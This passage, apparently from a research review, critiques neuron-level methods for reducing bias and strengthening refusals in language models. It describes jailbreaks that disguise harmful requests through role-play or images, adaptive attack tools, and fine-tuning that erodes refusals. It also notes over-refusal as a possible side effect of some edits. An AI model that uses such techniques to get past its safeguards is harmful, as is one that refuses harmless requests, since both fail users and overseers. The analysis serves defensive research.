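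*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much larger changes in accuracy. A 12-billion-weight Gemma model was 84.3% accurate on BBQ questions about gender with fixed options, 72.0% when it wrote its own answers and 34.8% when it answered on a rating scale. The order of the options also made a large difference.

I-CAN-Tune used lettered options both in training and on jailbroken BBQ. It would be easy to test how much the tuned models' scores depend on this format by giving them the same held-out questions with numbered options or no options.

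### Decisions and conversations

Research on bias in agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, is recent and its results are mixed. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had four models decide on job applicants, loans and medical cases, using profiles that were identical except for the name. Over 7,909 decisions, they found a consistent difference between groups in only four sets of hiring decisions. The difference was small, at most about a third of the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and names typical of white men scored lowest each time. Morla and colleagues do not claim that this holds for other models.

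They also show how easily such a test can find bias that isn't there. An earlier draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so even a perfectly fair model would have a ratio of about 2.25.

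Despite its name, AgentFairBench calls the model only once for each decision. Tang and colleagues come closer to a real interaction by having two copies of a model discuss a question over several rounds. They give one copy an identity, such as a Black physician, and count how often each copy moves towards the other's view after a disagreement. A fair model should move equally often whatever the identity. Across 8 million conversations, each model showed its own stable pattern of treating identities differently, and these patterns could carry over from one set of questions to another. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) looks at whether bias grows when several models work together. *BiasFreeBench* includes conversations of several turns but scores only the last response.

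Zhang and colleagues did not test their tuned models on matched résumés, word associations, choices between two people, long answers or conversations. The résumé test would be the most useful to run first because it needs only pairs of applications with different names, it involves a decision that affects people, and "can't tell" is not an acceptable answer. To be informative, it should include the company details that undid the anti-bias instructions and compare I-CAN-Tune with both LoRA and the original model.

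## Other fairness interventions: tuning one block, and editing neurons without training

I-CAN-Tune is one of several recent methods that try to make a model fairer by changing a small part of it. Another method trains a whole layer instead of scattered neurons, and others switch parts of the model off or turn them up without any training. I-CAN-Debias leaves open whether the neurons behind biased answers also matter for the model's other abilities, and whether changing them pushes the model towards a stereotype or away from it. Experiments with the other methods bear on both questions.

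### Training a single block

Gender bias about professions often appears in a model's choice of pronoun. After "The lifeguard laughed because", Llama-2-7B gives "he" a probability of 26% and "she" 12%. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a test from 262 professions and nine sentence openings like this one. Their bias score is the average gap between the two probabilities, so 0 is ideal.

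LFTF stands for "locating first and then fine-tuning". To choose what to train, Qin and colleagues run the training prompts through the model and measure how much each block (one layer's attention and feed-forward parts together) changes the vectors that pass through it:

score of block i = 1 − (H_i · H_{i+1}) / (‖H_i‖ ‖H_{i+1}‖)

H_i is a token's vector as it enters the block, and H_{i+1} is the same vector as it leaves. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so a block that doesn't change the vector's direction scores 0. The formula can't give more than 2, but the values reported for Qwen2.5-7B range from 206 to 2,878, so they must be sums over many tokens and prompts. The last of the model's 28 blocks scores highest and is the only one trained. The last block also scores highest in Llama-3-8B.

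This formula does not refer to gender. The first block of Qwen2.5-7B ranks second, with a score of 2,483, and the first and last blocks of a model may well change the vectors a lot whatever the text is about. Qin and colleagues show that the scores hardly vary between samples of prompts, but the scores could be stable without measuring bias. Repeating the calculation on sentences about the weather would show whether the ranking depends on gender. Qin and colleagues also did not train any other block for comparison.

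The loss function has a problem too. As printed, it is:

loss = P("he") + P("she")

Training lowers the loss, so this would push both probabilities towards zero, but the results show the opposite. After a prompt about a nurse, Llama-3-8B gave "he" 5% and "she" 50% before training, and 50.1% and 49.8% afterwards. Qin and colleagues say they adapted the usual cross-entropy loss, so they probably used −log P("he") − log P("she"), which is lowest when each probability is one half. One side effect is that the trained model almost never continues with any other word, as in "because the shift was over", though the original model did so almost half the time.

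A second test checks whether the model still uses information about gender. Each of its 786 prompts contains a hint such as "his" or "her". The score is the probability of the matching pronoun minus the probability of the other, so 1 is ideal.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun gap (0 is ideal) | Use of gender hints (1 is ideal) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.330 | 0.532 | 72.4 |
| Fairness prompt, no training | 0.169 | 0.583 | 72.4 |
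| Full fine-tuning | 0.013 | 0.007 | 73.0 |
| Last block only (LFTF) | 0.095 | 0.670 | 71.4 |

Full fine-tuning almost closed the pronoun gap, but the model then gave "he" and "she" nearly equal probabilities even when the text contained a hint. This is the same fault as answering "can't tell" to a disambiguated BBQ question. The fault did not show up in the model's MMLU score, which rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues mention that MMLU collapsed to about 30% after full fine-tuning, and the slight rise here makes it more likely that their collapse came from the settings they used.

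Training only the last block preserved the use of hints in Qwen2.5-7B, but not elsewhere. The hint score fell from 0.527 to 0.390 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.744 to 0.661 in Vicuna-7B, while the pronoun gap shrank by about two-thirds in both. (The starting scores for Llama-3-8B are identical to four decimals to those printed for Llama-2-7B, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Qin and colleagues also gave the tuned Qwen2.5-7B nine more general tests. Scores on question answering and programming barely changed, but accuracy fell from 50.2% to 36.9% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 21.4% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on GSM8K and a third on GSM-Plus, which Qin and colleagues call a slight decline. About 60 updates to roughly 3% of the weights, using short sentences about professions, were enough to cause this loss. MMLU fell by only one point,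 which matches the pattern Joshi and colleagues found. The general tests in I-CAN-Debias could not have revealed such a loss. Qin and colleagues give no mathematics scores for full fine-tuning, so we don't know whether training a single block limited the loss.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, traced how Llama-7B completes "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". They examined feed-forward neurons and the corresponding coordinates inside attention heads. Each of these adds a vector v to the running total x that the model has built up so far, and its importance is how much that addition raises the log probability of the next word w:

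importance = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

This finds neurons that act directly on the output, most of them in later layers. Yu and Ananiadou then look for earlier feed-forward neurons whose output vectors activate the important attention coordinates.

Some of the neurons they found are clearly related to gender. One coordinate of an attention head in layer 18 favours words like "himself" and "gentleman" when its value is positive and words like "herself" and "actress" when it is negative. Its value was 0.38 for the guard and −0.41 for the nurse. The same coordinate therefore supports both stereotypes, so one can't describe it as biased towards either gender.

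Other neurons were just as important for the biased answer but had no visible connection to gender. They respond to the marker that opens every text. Yu and Ananiadou call them general neurons. Zeroing two of them, both in layer 2, cut accuracy on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, from 63.5% to 31.5%, and accuracy on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model began to answer "3+5=" with 1. The activation of a neuron in layer 19 that makes the word "eight" more likely had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48, because changes in an early layer alter the input to every later one.

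These two neurons rank among the ten most important for gender bias across 1,000 sentences. A method that picks neurons only by their influence on biased answers would select them and ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues designed their CAN-Score partly to avoid such neurons, but performance on other tasks still fell by about a third after deactivation, which suggests that the score avoids them imperfectly.

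For their own selection, Yu and Ananiadou start with 150 candidate neurons and exclude any that act mainly at the opening marker. They then mask the remaining neurons one at a time, record the effect on gender bias and on arithmetic, and keep 50 to edit, apparently by zeroing them. For comparison, they trained LoRA on 1,000 sentences with the stereotype reversed, such as "The nurse is a man". The figures below are averages over their five models, four from the Llama and Vicuna families plus Llava, which also handles images.

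| Test | Original | 50 neurons edited | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, combined score (100 is ideal) | 59.5 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| WinoGender, gap between paired sentences (0 is ideal) | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| ARC, easy set | 73.0 | 72.0 | 67.7 |
| RACE | 65.1 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 |

The combined StereoSet score multiplies the language-modelling score by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score is 50 and falls to 0 at either extreme. Neuron editing improved the combined score by about one point and LoRA by five, but LoRA lost five points on ARC, compared with one for editing. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that editing gives the best balance, though this depends on how much one values fairness relative to general ability. They ran LoRA with a single crude objective, and a gentler run might have kept more ability for the same gain. The stable arithmetic score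 is weaker evidence than the StereoSet and WinoGender results, because they used arithmetic, but neither of those tests, to choose the neurons.

In one of their comparisons, a model looks fairer because it has forgotten what it knew. Editing the 50 feed-forward neurons with the largest activations reduced the WinoGender gap in Llama-2-7B from 1.02 to 0.08. This was the best fairness result for that model, close to the next best (0.14) and far ahead of the rest. But the edit also reduced ARC accuracy from 70.2% to 22.1%, slightly below random guessing.

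### Strengthening neurons that recognise bias

A model may complete a sentence with a stereotype and still answer correctly when asked whether the stereotype is a form of bias. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) try to use this knowledge in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*. Their method, KnowBias, strengthens the neurons that help the model recognise bias and does not change those that contribute to biased answers.

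They find these neurons with yes/no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" Five topics, three wordings and three social categories (gender, race and religion) give 45 questions. For each feed-forward neuron, they calculate how much it contributes to the probability of the right answer:

contribution = ā × ∫₀¹ (∂P(right answer) / ∂a at a = γā) dγ

Here a is the neuron's activation and ā is its normal value. The integral averages how steeply the probability rises as the activation increases from zero to ā in small steps. Pan and colleagues keep the neurons whose contribution is large on enough of the questions, then multiply those neurons' activations by a fixed factor above 1 whenever the model runs.

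KnowBias changes no weights, but multiplying the matching rows of W_down by the same factor would have an identical effect. It is therefore similar to the first version of I-CAN-Debias, which scaled up the weights of selected attention neurons and achieved little. The difference in results may come from the choice of neurons, the size of the factor or the tests.

Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven other methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. KnowBias had the best average rank on every model, but its gains were uneven. On one part of StereoSet, the combined score for gender rose from 70.0 to 85.9 in Llama-3.2-3B, while the scores for race and religion fell by two to three points in Qwen-3-4B.

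KnowBias preserved general ability less well than Yu and Ananiadou's edits did. Averaged over four tests of science and everyday reasoning, accuracy rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B and fell by 2.5 in Qwen-3-4B and 2.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. Pan and colleagues mark a result as a loss only if accuracy drops by at least 5% of its original value. Four of KnowBias's twelve results fell by between 4.8% and 5.0%, so none of these four was marked. All four tests have fixed answer options, so they don't measure the effect on mathematics or long answers.

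The most interesting result is transfer between social categories. Pan and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.2-3B with questions about one category and measured the StereoSet score on all three:

| Questions used to find the neurons | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 |
| Gender | 84.0 | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| Race | 85.5 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| Religion | 83.5 | 78.3 | 68.4 |

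Every set of neurons helped in every category, and neurons found with the religion questions helped no more with religion than those found with the gender questions. This fits the deactivation results in I-CAN-Debias, where neurons chosen for one category affected the other five. However, the method could partly select neurons that help with yes/no questions in general, because the questions for the three categories differ by a single word and the right answer to two of the three wordings is "yes". The results therefore do not establish that the neurons store knowledge about bias. Randomly chosen neurons worked much less well, but a stricter comparison would use neurons found with yes/no questions about cooking or geography.

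One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about what the score rewards. In an item about an Eritrean man, the original model gave 84% to a sentence in which he takes food to a homeless shelter and 11% to one in which he looks for a car to steal. Strengthening the neurons changed both figures to 50%. Pan and colleagues present this as successful debiasing because the two are equal, but the model became more than four times as likely to choose the stereotype.

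### Switching neurons off without knowing their direction

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, look for feed-forward neurons that respond to a change of social group. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". A neuron's score is the difference between its mean activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs P in a category:

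score = (1/|P|) × Σ |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

They then zero the input and output weights of the highest-scoring neurons. They do this in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which has more Spanish in its training data than most models.

The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the response. Suppose one neuron encourages the model to associate Muslims with violence and another discourages it, and both react equally strongly to the word "Muslim". They get the same score, but switching off the first reduces the bias and switching off the second increases it. The BBQ bias scores for religion, in percent, changed accordingly:

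| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Zeroing five neurons lowered the ambiguous score in the smaller model and raised it in the larger one, and zeroing more neurons reversed the effect in both. The effect also varied between individual texts. After the opening "A Black man was walking at night as a police officer approached", Llama-3.2-1B originally continued with "I'm going to shoot you". With five neurons zeroed, it wrote "I'm going to have to search you". Zeroing the same five neurons made a story about a Latino family more hostile, with neighbours who "started to hate them".

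These changes in BBQ scores are smaller than they look. On ambiguous questions, the bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a drop from 5.33% to 3.67% means that the difference fell from 32 answers to 22. Five answers switching from stereotyped to counter-stereotyped could cause that. Even the larger model's drop from 6.00% to 1.50% could come from about 14 such switches. Without a run on randomly chosen neurons, it is hard to tell how much of either drop is specific to the selected ones. The missing sign is a flaw in the score, and Martra and colleagues plan to correct it, but the experiment is only weak evidence of the flaw's effects.

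The paper's abstract reports that zeroing at most 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of general ability. That average comes from four runs with 5 or 20 neurons, and the 40-neuron run had no general tests. The percentage can also overstate how much ability was preserved, because it doesn't subtract the score a model would get by guessing. Llama-3.2-1B gets 32% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so a model that guessed every answer would still keep 78% of the original score. Scores on everyday reasoning tests are more informative, because the model does far better than chance on them, and they hardly changed. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability use separable circuits. A simpler explanation is that removing 20 of 131,072 feed-forward neurons usually has little effect, unless they include general neurons like those Yu and Ananiadou found.

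Another weakness of scoring neurons separately is that their effects may not add up. Switching off either of two components may reduce bias even though switching off both does not. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) therefore search for good combinations of attention heads. A model with N heads has 2^N combinations and testing one takes minutes, so they train small neural networks to predict the bias and perplexity of each combination. They then search for the combination with the lowest weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity, whereas the search in I-CAN-Debias placed no penalty on damage to other abilities.

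Across six models, switching off these heads reduced gender bias by up to 40%. It also reduced bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age. Bias here means that the model's continuations are more toxic for some groups than for others, so a model that was equally toxic about every group would get a perfect score. Dasu and colleagues measured general ability only by perplexity, which gives little information about reasoning or mathematics.

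### Fairness lost through privacy training

Training a model for another purpose can damage its fairness. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples of good answers to questions about private information. They then asked the models SALAD questions about privacy and unfair representation, and counted the answers that MD-Judge classified as appropriate. Zhang and colleagues used the same fairness questions and judge.

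| Qwen2-7B | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, privacy examples | 36.5 | 82.7 |
| LoRA, privacy examples | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, privacy and fairness examples | 54.2 | 79.0 |
| LoRA, privacy and fairness examples | 44.5 | 76.6 |
| SPIN | 75.0 | 84.5 |

Privacy training nearly halved the fairness score under full fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 fairness examples recovered only part of the loss, and under LoRA, adding them lowered the fairness score. Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B also became less fair after privacy training.

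Qian and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve both purposes, so that training for one pulls them away from what the other needs. Their remedy, first called DEAN and later SPIN, removes the shared parts without any training. What they call a neuron is a single weight w, and its importance on a set of examples is the average of:

| w × ∂L/∂w |

L is the loss on the example's answer, and the product estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They list the weights most important for fairness examples and, separately, those most important for privacy examples. They keep the weights on both lists, remove any that are also important for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining weights to zero. In Mistral-7B, each list contains only about 30 of the 59 million weights in a feed-forward matrix, so at most about 30 can be on both.

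The theoretical argument is that removing a component shared by two variables lowers their mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. Qian and colleagues confirmed that the model's internal vectors for fairness and privacy questions became less dependent on each other. But making two things more independent doesn't by itself improve either. It is puzzling that removing the weights most important for good answers improves them. The absolute value may be part of the explanation. As in *Fairness Pruning*, it hides the direction of a weight's effect, so some of the deleted weights may have been making good answers less likely. SPIN also worked when Qian and colleagues chose the weights using examples of unfair and privacy-violating answers, which fits this explanation.

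The fine-tuning results also have a simpler explanation, which is that training on any small, narrow dataset may weaken a model's careful responses in general. In Llama-2-7B, every kind of fine-tuning on the combined data lowered both scores, including the privacy score it was supposed to raise. Privacy training also lowered Qwen2-7B's score for handling toxic requests from 67.2 to 45.0. Shared weights could contribute, but the pattern would be much the same without them.

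The usual checks can easily miss a loss like this. MMLU has no questions about why some group "always complains", so a model can start to answer such questions with stereotypes and keep its MMLU score. Qian and colleagues don't report MMLU for the fine-tuned models, but they found that SPIN raised Qwen2-7B's fairness score by eight points while MMLU changed by 0.06, which shows that the two scores can change independently. A developer who trains a model for privacy, or for anything else, therefore has to test fairness directly.

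Some of SPIN's gains may come from over-refusal. The edited model's answers contain "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and the judge counts refusals as appropriate. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model is identifying unfair questions or just refusing more readily on sensitive subjects. Testing it on harmless questions that mention race or religion would help.

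### What training adds and what it risks

Editing can only strengthen, weaken or remove what a model already has. Training can teach it a specific distinction, such as the one between answerable and unanswerable questions in I-CAN-Tune's matched pairs. Zeroing or scaling neurons doesn't offer the same control. Training also seems more effective. In Yu and Ananiadou's comparison, LoRA improved the StereoSet score about four times as much as editing did.

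Training can teach a model unwanted behavior, because the model learns whatever lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning on pronouns taught Qwen2.5-7B to ignore gender hints, and training only its last block made it lose a quarter of its correct GSM8K answers. Editing neurons needs less data and is easy to undo by restoring the old values. The main danger is choosing the wrong neurons, which can immediately ruin the model or increase its bias.

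It would be convenient to rank these methods by their results, but the papers measure different things:

| Method | What it changes | Main fairness measure | Generated answers in the general tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-CAN-Tune | Attention neurons, by training | Accuracy on BBQ | No |
| LFTF | One block, by training | Gap between "he" and "she" | Yes, mathematics and code |
| Neuron editing | 50 feed-forward and attention neurons | StereoSet, WinoGender | Arithmetic only |
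| KnowBias | Feed-forward neurons, scaled up | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet | No |
| Fairness Pruning | 1 to 40 feed-forward neurons, zeroed | BBQ bias score | No |
| SPIN | Single weights, zeroed | Answers approved by MD-Judge | No mathematics or code |

Papers can report incompatible numbers even when they use the same measure. On disambiguated BBQ questions, Martra and colleagues report an overall bias score of 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. Pan and colleagues report about −0.7 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which would mean it contradicts the stereotype in about 85% of its answers. A model that reads the text correctly should score close to zero, so the two groups probably calculated the score differently. On SALAD's fairness questions, Mistral-7B scores 62% in Qian and colleagues' experiment and 96% in Zhang and colleagues'. In some of the examples that Qian and colleagues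 print, the unedited model continues the user's question instead of answering it, which suggests that the prompts lacked the usual chat formatting.

The only direct comparison between two of these methods is in the KnowBias experiments, which include LFTF as a baseline. By average rank, LFTF came last of the eight methods in one model and seventh in the other two, and it hardly changed the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its StereoSet score for gender went from 54.05 to 54.01. LFTF trains a model to balance two pronouns after the name of a profession, so we would expect little effect on race and religion. But it also had no clear effect on other tests of gender bias. This suggests that the large improvement on Qin and colleagues' own test, which reuses the professions and sentence openings from training, does not carry over to other kinds of question.

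## SN-Tune and NeST: tuning the neurons tied to refusal

Researchers have tested neuron tuning against unseen attacks more widely for refusal than for fairness. Refusal is simpler to train in one respect, because the right response to a harmful request stays the same however someone words it, while a fair answer depends on the question.

The two main methods are SN-Tune (safety neuron tuning), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, and NeST (neuron selective tuning), which Behrouzi and colleagues published in 2026. Each group reports that jailbreaks almost stopped working after training with its method. But when Behrouzi and colleagues ran SN-Tune on a different set of models, jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often on average than before training.

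### SN-Tune: training on fifty refusals

Zhao and colleagues search both the attention and feed-forward matrices for safety neurons. They run 200 documents with harmful requests through the model and measure the effect of deactivating each neuron, the same measure Zhang and colleagues later used. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if this effect exceeds a fixed threshold on every document.

Adding documents makes this condition harder to meet. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8,912 neurons met it with 10 documents and 2,329 with 200, but the number barely fell after that, to 2,314 with 800. About 2,300 neurons therefore respond strongly to every harmful request. However, the search includes no harmless requests, so a neuron that responds strongly to all text would also pass.

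Switching off the selected neurons, about 0.5% of those in the same model, raised the average attack success rate from 19.0% to 82.8%, while switching off as many random neurons raised it only to 21.9%. The average of MMLU and GSM8K fell from 70.6 to 67.6, compared with 68.4 for random neurons, so the selected neurons mattered little more for those tests than the random ones. Zhang and colleagues saw much larger side effects when they applied this criterion to biased questions, but they had deliberately chosen the settings that did the most damage.

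Zhao and colleagues train only the safety neurons, making one pass through 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful request. The learning rate is one millionth, and training takes about two minutes. They then test the model with direct requests and with three automated methods of writing jailbreaks. The harmful score is the average attack success rate across these four tests.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Circuit Breaker | SN-Tune |
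|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| ARC, challenge set | 73.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| GSM8K | 63.2 | 64.3 | 69.6 |

The harmful score also fell from 70.8 to 4.5 in Mistral-7B and from 93.5 to 3.0 in Vicuna-13B. The six-point gain on GSM8K is probably a misprint, because the three general scores for SN-Tune average 70.6 but the paper gives 68.4, which would fit a GSM8K score of about 63. General ability did not fall with either GSM8K score.

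The results don't show that tuning only selected neurons is what preserved general ability. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with only one other, Circuit Breaker, which trains LoRA modules to disrupt the internal vectors that lead to harmful output. They did not try full fine-tuning or ordinary LoRA on the same 50 documents, and so little training at such a low learning rate might do no harm with any method.

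Training for more than one pass through the documents sharply lowered Llama-2-7B's general score, even though most of the model stayed frozen. After ten passes, its harmful score and general score were both zero, as they would be for a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense. Even three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate cut the general score from the original model's 29.8 to 6.8. This is puzzling, because three passes at a tenth of the rate should move the weights less than one pass at the full rate, which did no damage. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting but don't address this discrepancy.

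Every training document is a refusal, so nothing in the training discourages over-refusal. General tests would reveal a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions only on sensitive subjects.

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in five languages, the safety neurons for any two languages usually overlapped by less than 30%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English may therefore not protect it against harmful requests in Thai or Vietnamese, but the researchers did not test a tuned model in other languages.

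### Keeping refusals through later training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the later training changes "foundation neurons", which the model uses for all kinds of text, and that some of these are also safety neurons. They find the foundation neurons by running the same search on Wikipedia articles. Their second method, RSN-Tune (R for "robust"), trains only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons.

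They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's training problems. The figures show the attack success rate, apparently only for direct requests, since the starting values match the earlier results for those requests.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After, no safety tuning | After, SN-Tune first | After, RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |

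After the mathematics training, SN-Tune's gains almost disappeared. Mistral-7B's rate for direct requests, which SN-Tune had brought down to zero in the main experiment, rose to 72%. RSN-Tune kept more of the benefit but still fell far short of full protection, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to having too few safety neurons outside the overlap. The models learned the mathematics about equally well in every case.

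An earlier experiment suggests that overlap is not the only problem. RSN-Tune lets later training change any neuron. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) instead froze the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. This preserved refusals only with ten training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen. The paper suggests that fine-tuning can create new routes through the network that bypass the frozen neurons. If so, protecting the original neurons can't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

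### How NeST chooses and trains neurons

NeST looks for feed-forward neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It has five steps.

1. Record activations. Behrouzi and colleagues run equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the outputs of W_gate and W_up in every layer. For each feed-forward neuron they keep only the highest value over the whole prompt, because a single word may reveal the harmful intent and an average would dilute it.

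2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these values whether a prompt is harmful:

 probability of harm = sigmoid(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations and w holds one learned weight for each neuron. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. A large positive weight means high activation of that neuron raises the predicted probability of harm.

3. Apply a threshold. They keep neurons whose probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

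4. Group the neurons. A clustering algorithm puts neurons together if their activations rise and fall on the same prompts. If no grouping is clear enough, all the selected neurons in that part of the layer form one cluster.

5. Train one shared update per cluster. Each selected neuron is a column of W_gate or W_up, and training adds the same vector u to every column in a cluster:

 new column = old column + u

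After training, they merge the updates into the original weights, as one can with LoRA.

Suppose a matrix has 30 selected columns of 4,096 weights each, grouped into two clusters. Training each column separately would mean learning 122,880 numbers. NeST learns only 8,192 because the columns in a cluster share one update, but it still changes all 122,880 weights. Likewise, the reported 0.4 million trained weights per model is the count of numbers learned, and NeST changes more weights than that. When Behrouzi and colleagues trained every selected column separately, they needed 5.3 million. NeST therefore changes about 5.3 million weights, or 0.07% of the average model, the same share that I-CAN-Tune changed in the two Llama models.

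The shared updates also make NeST closely related to LoRA. LoRA trains two thin matrices, while NeST trains only one and fixes the other as a table of ones and zeros that records which column belongs to which cluster. *SafeNexus* (2026) combines the two approaches more directly by masking LoRA so that it updates only neurons important for safety across text, images and audio. This trains less than 0.05% of the language model's weights.

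The selection method gives only limited evidence that the chosen neurons are tied to refusal. A threshold based on standard deviations will nearly always select some neurons, because any large set of probe weights has some far above the average. All the harmless prompts also come from Natural Reasoning, a collection of difficult reasoning questions, so the probe could partly learn to tell reasoning questions from other kinds of request. The selection is fairly stable, though. Behrouzi and colleagues measured the overlap between runs as the number of neurons both runs chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 77% when they changed the random seed and 90% when they changed the source of harmful prompts.

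The clusters seem to matter little for refusal. Jailbreaks succeeded 1.5% of the time with a single shared update for each part of a layer, compared with 1.1% for the standard version and 0.3% when every neuron had its own update.

### Jailbreaks outside the training data

Behrouzi and colleagues train on about 20,000 examples. Half are direct harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, paired with refusals, and half are Natural Reasoning questions with helpful answers. WildJailbreak also contains jailbreak versions, which disguise a harmful request, for instance through role-play. The researchers leave these out of training and use 1,000 of them for testing. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, flags unsafe answers.

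They repeated the test with 1,000 prompts from a different collection, JailBreakV-28k, and then with a different judge, Llama Guard. All figures are average attack success rates across ten models with 1 to 16 billion weights.

| Method | Trained weights (millions) | WildJailbreak | JailBreakV-28k | Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,616.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
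| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker, original data | 29.3 | 27.1% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Circuit Breaker, with added WildJailbreak data | 29.3 | 61.9% | 53.1% | 26.0% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

NeST nearly matched full fine-tuning on both sets of jailbreaks while training a tiny fraction of the weights. The worst result on WildJailbreak was 5.3%, for gemma-7b-it. These results are good evidence that refusals learned from direct requests can carry over to disguised ones.

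Full fine-tuning transferred just as well, however, and LoRA did fairly well too, so the transfer must come largely from the training examples and doesn't depend on selecting neurons. This kind of transfer is also easier, since a jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not the right response. I-CAN-Tune likewise kept most of its gains on jailbroken BBQ but lost them on tasks that required a different kind of answer.

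Behrouzi and colleagues kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts, but don't say whether the underlying requests also differed. If a disguised test request asks for something the model learned to refuse in its direct form, only the disguise is new. The JailBreakV-28k results reduce this concern because those prompts come from another source.

NeST's advantage over LoRA is less certain than it looks in the first column. With Llama Guard as judge, the difference is half a point, and NeST did better in only six of the ten models. Behrouzi and colleagues also used LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible, to keep the number of trained weights close to NeST's, and a higher rank might have closed the gap. LoRA's settings still seem to have varied, since it trained 0.6 million weights in Phi-4 and 18.8 million in Qwen2.5-14B, two models of about the same size.

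NeST never trains on jailbreaks, but *NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for inspecting a model's safety neurons, trains on ones that have already worked. It adapts the method of Zhao and colleagues by excluding neurons that matter for ordinary text and training only the rest. This takes less than a minute for a model with 8 billion weights. It is a convenient way to repair a known weakness, but a good score on similar jailbreaks afterwards would be weak evidence that the model can resist new ones.

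An attacker can also adapt to the model's replies. Behrouzi and colleagues tested this with a tool that repeatedly alters jailbreaks and keeps the promising ones. In 20,000 attempts on Phi-4, NeST cut the tool's success rate from 0.78% to 0.03%, or from about 156 successes to 6. But the tool was weak even before NeST was applied, compared with the WildJailbreak prompts, which had succeeded 25% of the time on the same model. An attacker may also need only one success. They did not test attackers with access to the model's weights, because NeST is meant for models that people can only prompt.

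NeST also reduced the average attack success rate on four models that accept both text and images, from 55.3% to 1.1%. The tests included requests written inside a picture.

### Why did SN-Tune's result reverse?

Zhao and colleagues found that SN-Tune left the three instruction-tuned models they tested with harmful scores of 2.0 to 4.5. Behrouzi and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, but in their main test the average attack success rate after SN-Tune was 50.4%. In seven of their ten models, jailbreaks succeeded more often after SN-Tune than before any tuning.

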